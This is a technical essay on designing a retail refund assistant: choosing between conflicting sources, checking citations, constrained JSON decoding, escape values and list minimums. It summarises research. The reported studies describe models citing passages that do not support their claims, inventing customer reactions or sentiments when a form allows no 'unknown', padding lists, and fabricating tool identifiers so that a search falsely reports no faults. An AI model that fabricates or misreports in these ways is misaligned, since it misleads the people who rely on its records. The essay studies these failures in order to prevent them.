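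A medical or legal assistant is a harder case because it handles both kinds of fact. Its builder can rank documents first for local matters, such as a hospital's opening hours, and let the model use its general knowledge to challenge a document on established science. Lai and Huang found that, for public facts, combining a warning about misleading passages with priority for the model's own knowledge made all five models adopt false answers less often. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

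Asking the model to check the document had bad side effects. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then to answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 adopted 74.8% of false answers with this prompt, compared with 42.7% with the looser rule. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. On later events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer false answers but also lost 16 points of accuracy with true passages. When a passage names no source, a model can check little except whether it reads coherently, and a well-written false passage also reads coherently.

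The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to choose which source to trust when sources conflict as an open problem. It recommends tests that pair the same question with true updates, false updates and insufficient evidence, and that specify which source should prevail. A retailer can run a small version by changing the 21 days in a test copy of the policy to 17 or 24. The assistant should follow the changed number every time it appears in the policy, but not when it appears on a help page instead.

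### What to ask for in a citation

The simplest citation requirement is a source identifier, such as a document name and section number. A program can confirm that the section exists and belongs to an admissible document, which catches the invented section numbers mentioned earlier. This check doesn't show whether the section supports the answer or whether the model used it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The refund assistant could therefore give the 30-day figure from memory and still cite "returns policy, section 4".

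An exact quotation is easier to test because code can search for the words in the cited section. Asking for the quotation before the answer may also help, since a model that has just copied "within 21 days of delivery" is much more likely to use 21 in the deadline. If the answer comes first, the model may look for a quotation that justifies it.

The builder can also add citations once the answer is complete. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports substantial gains from matching each generated citation to the closest passage at that stage. The score measures how similar in meaning the cited text is to the claim. Adding citations this way makes an answer easier to check, but it can also attach a respectable source to a statement that the model wrote from memory without using that source.

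Bad citations matter more because readers trust cited answers. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes research in which a citation raised people's trust in an answer, but further citations did not raise it further. A false answer with one irrelevant citation may therefore gain as much trust as a well-supported one.

### How often the cited passage supports the claim

Most recent models cite sources that exist, but those sources often don't fully support the claims. In a 2025 study of medical answers that *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also summarises, Wu and colleagues found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their cited sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

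*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited citations in answers to open biomedical questions and found the same pattern in newer models. Of the real papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited, 41% supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% didn't support it. For Qwen3.6, the shares were 30%, 50% and 20%. A second model judged support from only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text of some papers.

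These models chose from an enormous literature, whereas a refund assistant has a few pages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, come closer to that situation. They gave 14 models relevant sections from four clinical guidelines and 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The models had to follow each claim with a section identifier and a short exact quotation. Code checked the wording, and a second model judged whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. In another run, the researchers changed one instruction and asked for a quotation that supported "EVERY point the claim makes". The table gives the results for six of the models, as shares of all claims:

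| Model | Claim has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after the changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached an exact quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The main difficulty for good models is now that they claim more than their quotations support. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to a pregnant patient. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention the 12 weeks.

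Few of these additions seem to have been invented. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had received and found the missing support for most of the partly supported claims. With those claims counted, Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Its low initial score mostly reflects long sentences with short quotations. But a reader who wants to verify the answer still has to go back to the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

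The changed instruction is easy to adopt and worth copying. Among claims with an exact quotation, it raised the rate of full support in all 14 models, by 11.3 points on average. GPT-4.1 mini did worse overall only because it attached fewer exact quotations. Since every model wrote the claim before the quotation, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of quoting first.

### Checking the citations

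Code should do as much of the checking as possible. A program can check identifiers against a list and quotations against the source text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. A second model is worth using only to judge whether a quotation supports the claim.

How well a second model judges support for a claim depends on what it is given. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the question, the claim and the quotation. On a sample of 70 pairs, it agreed with one human annotator on 91% and with the other on 89%, about as often as the two humans agreed with each other. The choice of judge still affects the figures. The main judge rated 79% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 66% as fully supported.

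*GhostCite* (2026) got much worse results on a different task. It asked 13 models with web search to classify 100 references, half of them valid and half invalid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. A retailer should therefore use a program, rather than a model, to check whether section 4 of the policy exists.

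For the refund assistant, the prompt could add:

> Before you fill in the decision, copy the policy sentence that sets the return period into the source field, word for word, with its section number. If you cannot find that sentence, set the decision to "refer". Also quote any other sentences you need to support a charge or condition you apply.

The program that receives the record looks for the sentence in the policy that was in force on the order date. If it finds "within 21 days of delivery", it adds 21 days to the delivery date in the order record and compares the result with the deadline of 22 October. If any check fails, it sends the case to staff. A check that fails because of a harmless copying error produces a false refusal, so the shop should count how many rejected records were correct.

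The check has to specify the permitted document, because a search through everything the model received would find the help page's 45 days word for word, and a second model would confirm that the sentence supports a deadline of 15 November. Even an exact quotation from the right policy can mislead if another clause changes the result. If the paragraph after the 21-day sentence gives customers longer to return gifts, neither the search nor the second model would detect the missing exception.

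## Requiring a format, and what it does to accuracy

The shop's payment program needs the four-field refund record every time. It can't process a paragraph of prose, even one that correctly explains that no refund is due. The usual format for such records is JSON, which puts named fields and their values inside braces.

### Asking, retrying or blocking

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt, but success rates vary widely. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models for answers in JSON or one of three other formats, and 55.7% of the outputs had the right form. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for JSON on school maths questions, and success rates ranged from 0.2% to 98.6%. A strict program rejects some outputs that a person would accept, such as JSON placed at the end of a long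 explanation or wrapped in the Markdown marks used to display code.

The builder can also check each output and retry if it fails. According to JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes the alternative, retries multiply the cost, add seconds or minutes, and may never succeed. Retrying also needs some randomness in the decoder, or the same mistake usually recurs.

Constrained decoding prevents the mistake by blocking any token that would lead to it.

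### How constrained decoding works

The builder starts with a schema. For the refund record, the schema lists the four fields and the values each can take. For example, the amount must be a number, and the decision must be "approve", "deny" or "refer". Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every permitted text character by character. One rule might require a record to start with a brace, and another might require the decision field to continue with one of the three words.

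As the model generates, a parser takes the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar permits next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. A token is permitted if at least one complete, valid record begins with the text so far plus that token. If the model's vocabulary splits "deny" into "den" and "y", only "y" is permitted after "den".

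The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

P_C(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

Z = the sum of P(token | text so far) over all permitted tokens

Suppose the assistant has reached the decision field in the headphones case, where the right value is "deny". With made-up probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the step looks like this:

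| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| deny | 0.24 | yes | 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40 |
| refer | 0.06 | yes | 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 |
| partial | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| all others | 0.15 | no | 0 |

Blocking raised the probability of the right answer and the wrong ones in the same proportion. If the shop ran this request 100 times without blocking, and the rest of each record was fine, it would expect 24 correct records, 36 wrong ones in the right format, and 40 that its program rejects and staff receive instead. With blocking, it would expect 40 correct records, 60 wrong ones, and no rejections to pass to staff. Accuracy goes up, but the number of false approvals that reach the payment program also rises, from 30 to 50.

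The guarantee therefore covers an output's format but not its accuracy. An output can still break the format if it hits its length limit, which may be why only 92.2% of outputs were valid when Lee and colleagues used constrained decoding.

Another objection to required formats used to be that they slowed models down, because a simple implementation tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, and presents a method that does most of the computation in advance. The method finds the permitted tokens for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and models run almost as fast with it as without any constraint.

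### Distorted probabilities

At each step, blocking rules out tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce a valid output after each remaining token. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) showed that this can distort the probabilities of whole outputs.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt an example from that paper. A model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1, and assigns equal probability to all 32 strings. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A decoder that kept the model's relative probabilities for these 17 strings would give each a probability of 1/17. With blocking, the first digit is 0 half of the time, and after a 0 the decoder permits only more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 has probability 1/32.

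Checking and retrying has no such bias. If the builder discards invalid strings and samples again, each valid string comes up 1/17 of the time, after about two attempts on average. Retrying may therefore be better in principle when the model usually gets the format right.

Özgü and colleagues correct the distortion with a small add-on model that uses the parser's position to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. In their tests on formal logic and database queries, the corrected probabilities were roughly four to five times closer to the ideal ones by a standard measure, and generation took at most 25% longer. They measured closeness to the model's own probabilities, which isn't the same as accuracy. If the model gives the 45-day window the highest probability, a perfect correction will keep it highest.

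### Does a required format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over accuracy by comparing free text with required formats on five models. On school maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema, although almost all of its JSON was readable. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally reduced accuracy more than looser ones. They often did no harm on classification tasks, where the model only picks a label, and sometimes helped.

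Much of the lost accuracy came from how the researchers asked for JSON. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before working through the problem. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, found that one JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, the fields or even JSON. With a proper prompt and a worked example, Llama-3-8B got 73% of these puzzles right when Kurt only asked for JSON and 77% with constrained decoding. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, but the flaws in the prompt are obvious. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a re-examination on the blog dylancastillo.co, accepted the criticism but still concluded that structured outputs can reduce performance.

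Lee and colleagues tested the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, on maths, science and logic questions in four formats, for 72 combinations in all. Structured output significantly changed accuracy in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the prompt alone was enough. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. A likely reason is that asking for structure shortens the model's working. In 71% of paired answers the structured version was shorter than the free-form one, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most.

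Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about the decoder's share. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on puzzles with computable answers. The main run produced 15,000 outputs in five modes. Two of those modes matter here, with 3,000 outputs each:

| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Answer-only schema enforced |
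|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even in broken JSON | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The last row shows the pattern from the refund example. Nearly all of the broken outputs turned into valid wrong ones.

In Ray's second test, which was closer to office work, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the schema was enforced, every entry still fitted it, but only 48.0% were correct. One entry for a 30-minute meeting with Leo had the right date, time, person and topic but a length of 180 minutes, which calendar software would have accepted.

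Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking cannot do this if two conditions hold. The prompt must ask for the same format that the decoder enforces and the evaluation accepts, and the grammar must permit the right answer. The proof is short. Blocking divides the probability of each permitted token by that step's Z, so the probability of a complete right answer Y becomes:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y)

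Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it can't exceed one, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If the model would never break the format on the way to the right answer, every Z is one and the result stays the same. The proof treats the model's reasoning as fixed and covers only the answer that follows.

To test this, Nguyen and colleagues had ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solve problems, and used an eleventh to convert some of the answers. They compared decoding with and without constraints under identical prompts. Besides enforcing the format, they tried restricting the answer to plausible values, such as exactly four letters for the last-letter puzzle. These are the accuracies on that puzzle for five of the models:

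| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, prompt only | Same, format enforced | Reasoning first, then JSON, prompt only | Same, format enforced | Same, answer limited to four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 8.4% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
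| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing the format didn't lower the average accuracy of any of the ten models on this puzzle. The biggest gains overstate the benefit, though. Qwen3.5-9B's jump from 23.1% to 86.7% depends on scoring that rejects readable answers with small formatting errors, and a few lines of code could have recovered many of those answers. When the models reasoned first, enforcing the format alone added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten.

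The four-letter limit had a larger effect. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the limit, it wrote "oyaa". The limit works because the length of a last-letter answer is known in advance. A refund deadline also has a known form, but 15 November and 22 October both fit it, so requiring that form can't rule out the wrong date.

### Can both papers be right?

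The two papers score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in broken JSON as wrong. Ray's drop from 19.7% to 11.0% is the result when such answers count as right, and it shrinks to one point if only usable records count. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, which may account for part of the 1.6 points they attribute to the decoder.

Scoring doesn't fully explain how required formats affect accuracy. Ray's one-point drop is an average over three models that behaved very differently. By the same strict standard, the two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2 gained about 16 (calculated from Ray's other figures). SmolLM2 had been poor at producing JSON unaided, so it had more to gain. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) also found that constraints help small models more than large ones when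 the constraint fits the task.

The calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof because every entry was valid in both runs. The proof covers any set of complete outputs that the grammar permits. If the prompt, settings and accepted format had been the same in both runs, an entry that was already valid would have lost no probability. A decoder that always picks the most likely token would have reproduced it exactly, and one that samples could have done worse only by chance. Chance doesn't explain a drop of 43.5 points over 200 requests, so something other than the blocking itself must have differed between the runs, and there are several possibilities. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither paper tested it.

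The prompt in Ray's appendix specifies JSON and the name of the calendar tool, but none of the six fields that the schema requires inside the entry. The schema also forbids extra fields. A small model could hardly produce all six names 200 times in a row without being given them, so the prompt-only run probably used a fuller prompt or a more lenient check than the appendix shows. If the enforced run used the short prompt, the decoder was forcing the model into a format that the prompt hadn't described, which was Kurt's complaint about the 2024 study.

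**Field order.** The request gives the meeting's length first, but the schema lists it after the date and start time. JSON checkers normally accept fields in any order, but many constrained decoders require the schema's order. Of the 104 wrong entries in the enforced run, 102 had a wrong length and no other error. This suggests a cause specific to this field or its position. A general shortage of reasoning capacity is an unlikely explanation, since the model only had to copy the number from the request.

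**Spacing and tokens.** A grammar may prescribe line breaks and spaces between fields, even though a checker ignores them. The model then has to write in an unfamiliar layout, perhaps with a colon and a space as two tokens where it would normally use one. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches between tokens and grammar can significantly lower accuracy.

**Decoding settings and software.** Ray doesn't report how much randomness the decoder used. Nguyen and colleagues used none except on competition maths, and Lee and colleagues used the full amount. With the answer-only schema, SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran the model, one of which needed a patch before it worked. Ray repeated the answer-only runs on the second program, but not the calendar test.

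A grammar can be narrower than the check that follows it, for example in field order or spacing. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this themselves. If the shop's program accepts JSON wrapped in code marks but the grammar doesn't, the decoder blocks the model's usual opening and the proof no longer applies. In one of their side experiments, they asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but let the decoder produce only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. They present this as encouraging for filtering out banned words, but it also shows that a mismatch between prompt and schema can reduce accuracy.

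The tests by Lee and colleagues may contain another example. Their XML grammar for maths answers forbids the signs "<" and ">", which mathematical working often needs. Enforcing XML on maths questions lowered accuracy by a further four to eight points in five of the six open-weight models. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points when the prompt only asked for XML and 59.4 when the service enforced it, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON. The banned signs are another possible cause, but nobody has tested that.

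So both papers can be right. The proof is sound, and it covers blocking under matched conditions. Ray measured a complete system in which those conditions very probably didn't hold, as they won't in many real deployments. The 43.5-point loss is a poor estimate of constrained decoding's effect on accuracy, but it shows how badly a system can fail while every record passes the format check. The proof's second condition fails when information is missing and the record has no way to mark it as missing, because the grammar then can't permit the right answer.

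### Reason first, format afterwards

These papers all support having a model work out the answer before it fills in fields, however much of the accuracy loss comes from the decoder. In the last-letter table, Llama3-8B got almost nothing right when it reasoned inside JSON, whether or not the format was enforced, and more than half right when it reasoned first.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much accuracy depends on leaving room for that reasoning. On hard competition maths, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 17.0% when the prompt allowed only a JSON object with the answer. Adding a reasoning field raised this to 58.7%. With a long template of many fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because half of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the same template, though it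 never hit the limit. An equally detailed request for prose lowered its score only to 53.7%, so the format itself accounts for most of that loss. Fan tested formats requested in prompts and through the providers' tool interfaces, but not strict constrained decoding.

Stronger models lose less accuracy when a format is required. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with structure than without. Haiku did badly in Fan's tests, but the two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used simpler formats and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan found a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on very hard maths, but the difference is only seven problems and could be chance. A refund decision is much easier than the tasks in these tests, so requiring a short record will probably reduce a current large model's accuracy very little. A shop that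 runs a small model on its own computers risks a larger drop.

There are three ways to put the reasoning first. The simplest is a reasoning field at the top of the schema, which requires nothing extra but keeps the reasoning inside the format. The second is to use another call to convert a finished free-text answer into a record. Lee and colleagues compared this with single-pass structured output in 72 combinations and found that it significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in two. However, the second call takes extra time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. The third is to reason first and format afterwards within one reply, which Fan found recovered 80% to 87% of the loss for the two weaker models.

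The third way, described in *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on constrained decoding. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before they reply get much the same benefit. When Lee and colleagues tested models with that feature switched on, accuracy improved significantly in 43 of 72 combinations but worsened in 11.

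The refund assistant also needs a different field order. Its prompt tells it to copy the policy sentence into the source field before it decides, but the record lists the decision first and the source last. A decoder that enforces that order makes the instruction impossible to follow. The schema should put the source first, and the prompt should describe the same order:

> First work through the case in plain text. Find the policy sentence that sets the return period, find the delivery date in the order record, and calculate the deadline. Then write RECORD, followed by one JSON object with the fields source, deadline, decision and amount, in that order.

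The decoder lets the model write freely until the word RECORD, then enforces the schema. The shop's program passes on only the record, so the customer doesn't see the text before it.

Ray recommends logging whether a record is valid separately from whether it is correct, and tracking the share of records that are valid but incorrect. In the example with 100 runs, blocking raised validity from 60% to 100%, and a shop that watched only this number would miss the extra false approvals. The program can count valid records by itself, but to count correct ones, the shop has to recalculate the deadline from the order record or have staff check a sample.

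A quick test before launch can also reveal a mismatch between the prompt, grammar and checker. The shop runs a few hundred saved requests with the same prompt, once with blocking and once without, and has the decoder always pick the most likely token. Any record that passes the checker without blocking should be identical with blocking, apart from rare differences caused by numerical variation between runs. If many of these records differ, the grammar is rejecting something that the checker accepts, and the builder should compare field order and spacing first.

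## Designing fields so that missing information can be reported

Suppose the shop starts deducting a fee for opened boxes and adds a required field for the condition of the goods to the refund record. The field accepts "unopened", "opened" or "damaged". Many customers never mention the condition, which leaves no basis for choosing any of the three values.

The shop could add an escape value, a permitted value that lets the model report missing information. It might be "not stated", or null, which is JSON's marker for an empty field. With made-up probabilities, the decoder's choice looks like this:

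| Value | Escape value permitted | No escape value |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 0.90 | 0 |
| unopened | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| opened | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30 |
| damaged | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 |

Over 100 such requests, the model would invent a condition 10 times with the escape value and 100 times without it. Without the escape value, a decoder that always picks the most likely value would write "unopened" every time. The probability of "unopened" after blocking would be 0.60, although the model had originally given it only 0.06. The proof that blocking doesn't make answers worse doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the grammar permits the right answer.

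An escape value such as "not stated" helps only if the model is likely to choose it. If the probability of "not stated" were 0.02 instead of 0.90, allowing it would prevent only two invented values in 100.

### One unanswerable question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how models behave when a form asks for something the input doesn't contain. Thirteen models received social media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one case) but no text from any reply. They had to describe how people had reacted, in one of three formats:

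- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON in which every field had an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- JSON with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

Any concrete reaction was invented, so code could score the JSON without a judge. A second model graded the prose. Each model answered 40 times per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 53 times in each JSON format. These are the shares of answers with an invented reaction:

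| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82% to 100% | 98% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a format causing invented answers. When it answered in prose, its output almost always noted that no replies had been provided. When only the format was changed, to a form with no place for that answer, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

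Usman stresses that ten of the thirteen models reached 100% in the last column, but eight of the nine open models had already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the result is weaker evidence against forms than it seems. Sonnet did slightly worse in prose than in JSON. Only GPT-5.5 went from reliable to unreliable when fields were required, though requiring them had a moderate effect on the smaller Gemma.

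Haiku's rate was 0% because in all 40 runs it broke the format and wrote a prose explanation of why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus broke the format in 39 of its 53 runs. This is tolerable for a refund desk, since the payment program rejects the reply and staff get the case. But Usman only asked these closed models for JSON in the prompt and didn't test them with constrained decoding, which would have made a prose reply impossible. A retailer that enforces its schema therefore can't assume that Haiku would stay at 0%.

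The posts were synthetic and in English. Usman reached the closed models through their makers' command-line programs, which may add their own instructions. Usman tested no Gemini model and nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the study leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### Escape values that models don't use

Usman concludes that all nine open models ignored the escape values, but Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing a reaction in 40% of its runs. The other eight avoided it in at most 8%.

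Usman tested whether models would use the escape value if the decoder offered it directly, using five open models and constrained decoding, with 40 runs each. The models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of runs when the grammar had no escape value, and in all 200 runs when it had one. They never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

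Usman interprets this pattern as the model refusing to use the escape value when doing so would mean not giving an answer. The counts are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model could be assigning the value almost no probability even though the format permits it.

A similar weakness appears when models choose tools. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests in English and Korean, each with a list of ten tools that didn't fit. The prompt told the models to answer "None" when no tool fit, and the enforced list of allowed answers included "None". Compared with free generation, enforcement clearly lowered the share of correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly raised it in none. It also made the same models better at picking a tool when one did fit. Part of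 the drop in correct refusals came from limiting the answer to one line. In one combination, that limit alone lowered the share by 20 points, and adding the enforced list raised it by 19.5. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, so the result is a warning for organizations that run a small model themselves.

The builder might instead forbid guessing in the prompt. In an earlier version of Usman's task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. Usman then tested the instruction with the JSON format that had no escape values, running ten trials on each of six models. The instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it filled the record with nulls, and Opus rarely invented anything either way.

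Ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the ban may sometimes work even for GPT-5.5. But the refund prompt contains the same contradiction. It forbids any period that isn't in the policy, while the schema requires a deadline even when the policy doesn't give one.

A model's size doesn't predict whether it will break the format or fill it in. The smallest Claude model broke it, the middle one filled it in, and the largest mostly broke it. Usman attributes these results to differences in training.

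### Closed lists, free text and unnecessary fields

In a second test, Usman gave the four closed models 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The tickets listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with escape values, and something in every record without them. But the fields differed sharply:

| Required field | Records in which GPT-5.5 invented the content |
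|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment, from a closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints, with a minimum number | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation, as free text | 0 of 20 |

For a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, the model typically chose "frustrated" as the sentiment. In the quotation field, it wrote that no quotation was available. A model can report missing information in a free-text field, but not in a closed list that lacks an option such as "unknown".

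None of the three Claude models invented anything on the tickets, not even Sonnet, which had invented public reactions 90% of the time. When the form had no escape values, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON of its own design that a program could read, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four models filled in every field correctly when the tickets included the transcript, so the refusals didn't come from general caution. Sonnet's two results show that a model's behavior on one form doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another.

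Not every closed list should be replaced with free text. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant whose search tools accepted any text as an identifier. In 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. When someone asked about faults at a bonding station, the model searched for an invented identifier, found no records, and reported that the station had no faults. A closed list of real identifiers would have prevented this, but it would also have needed an escape value so that the model could avoid searching for the wrong station if none of them fitted. If a field accepts free text, a program can check the value against a database and treat an unknown identifier as an error, never as an empty result.

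A form should leave out fields that the model doesn't need to fill in. In *SilentProbe* (2026), models called a live web service whose tool description offered twenty fields for a task that needed three. Some models filled in fields whose values they couldn't know, such as the marker for the next page of results. Two did so in every call and five never did. The average number of fields filled in was 5.4, and it fell to exactly three when the researchers removed the seventeen unneeded fields. The refund record therefore shouldn't ask the model for the customer's account number or the delivery date, which the shop's program can copy from the order.

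### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require a minimum number of entries in a list. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested what happens when the document contains fewer. They used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, each containing zero to six items of the kind requested. They asked eight open-weight models to list the items, with and without a stated count.

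One email contained a single request, about how much time a colleague would spend on certain matters, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence explaining that the accounting group realised this was a guess, and "Thanks, Alan". All three entries came from the email, but the last two are not requests.

The table covers documents with fewer items than the stated count of three or five. The decoder enforced the minimum in the last two rows. In the other rows, the count appeared only in the prompt or the schema shown to the model.

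| Count given to the model | Lists longer than the true list |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to" the count, in words | 42.7% |
| "Exactly" the count, in words | 50.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum, plus a line that fewer is fine | about 31% |
| Minimum, enforced | 90.1% |
| Minimum, enforced, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% |

Models make extraction errors even when the schema sets no count, which explains the 34.5%. Barali and Paudel therefore looked only at lists that a model had got exactly right without a count. Adding a minimum to the schema made 35.2% of these lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. A minimum added no entries when the document already held enough items. These controls are good evidence that the models were adding entries to reach the minimum.

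Barali and Paudel count padding as a failure because the models were instructed to list the items in the document, and a padded list passes every format check. They accept in part the objection that the models were only following the schema. For a builder, this objection changes only who is at fault, because the downstream program receives a false list either way.

Of the surplus entries produced under a stated minimum, their software classed 62.9% as real text of the wrong kind and 29.5% as invented. The invented share is less certain, and falls to 23.4% after correction against the researchers' own labels. A program that checked whether each entry appeared in the source document would have passed 46.6% of the surplus entries. The refund assistant's citation check has the same gap, because it searches the policy for the quoted sentence. If a form required three supporting quotations, the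 model could add two irrelevant sentences from the right policy, and both would pass.

The fixes have drawbacks. Adding the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones", with the number in place of k, removed the padding effect on average, but the share of true items that models left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. Permitting "N/A" under an enforced minimum still left half of the lists too long. The two smallest models barely used "N/A" and padded more than 80% of their lists. Across all documents, though, models missed the fewest true items with a minimum enforced. An enforced minimum might therefore suit a search for safety warnings that a person will read through afterwards, but it doesn't suit a record that triggers a payment.

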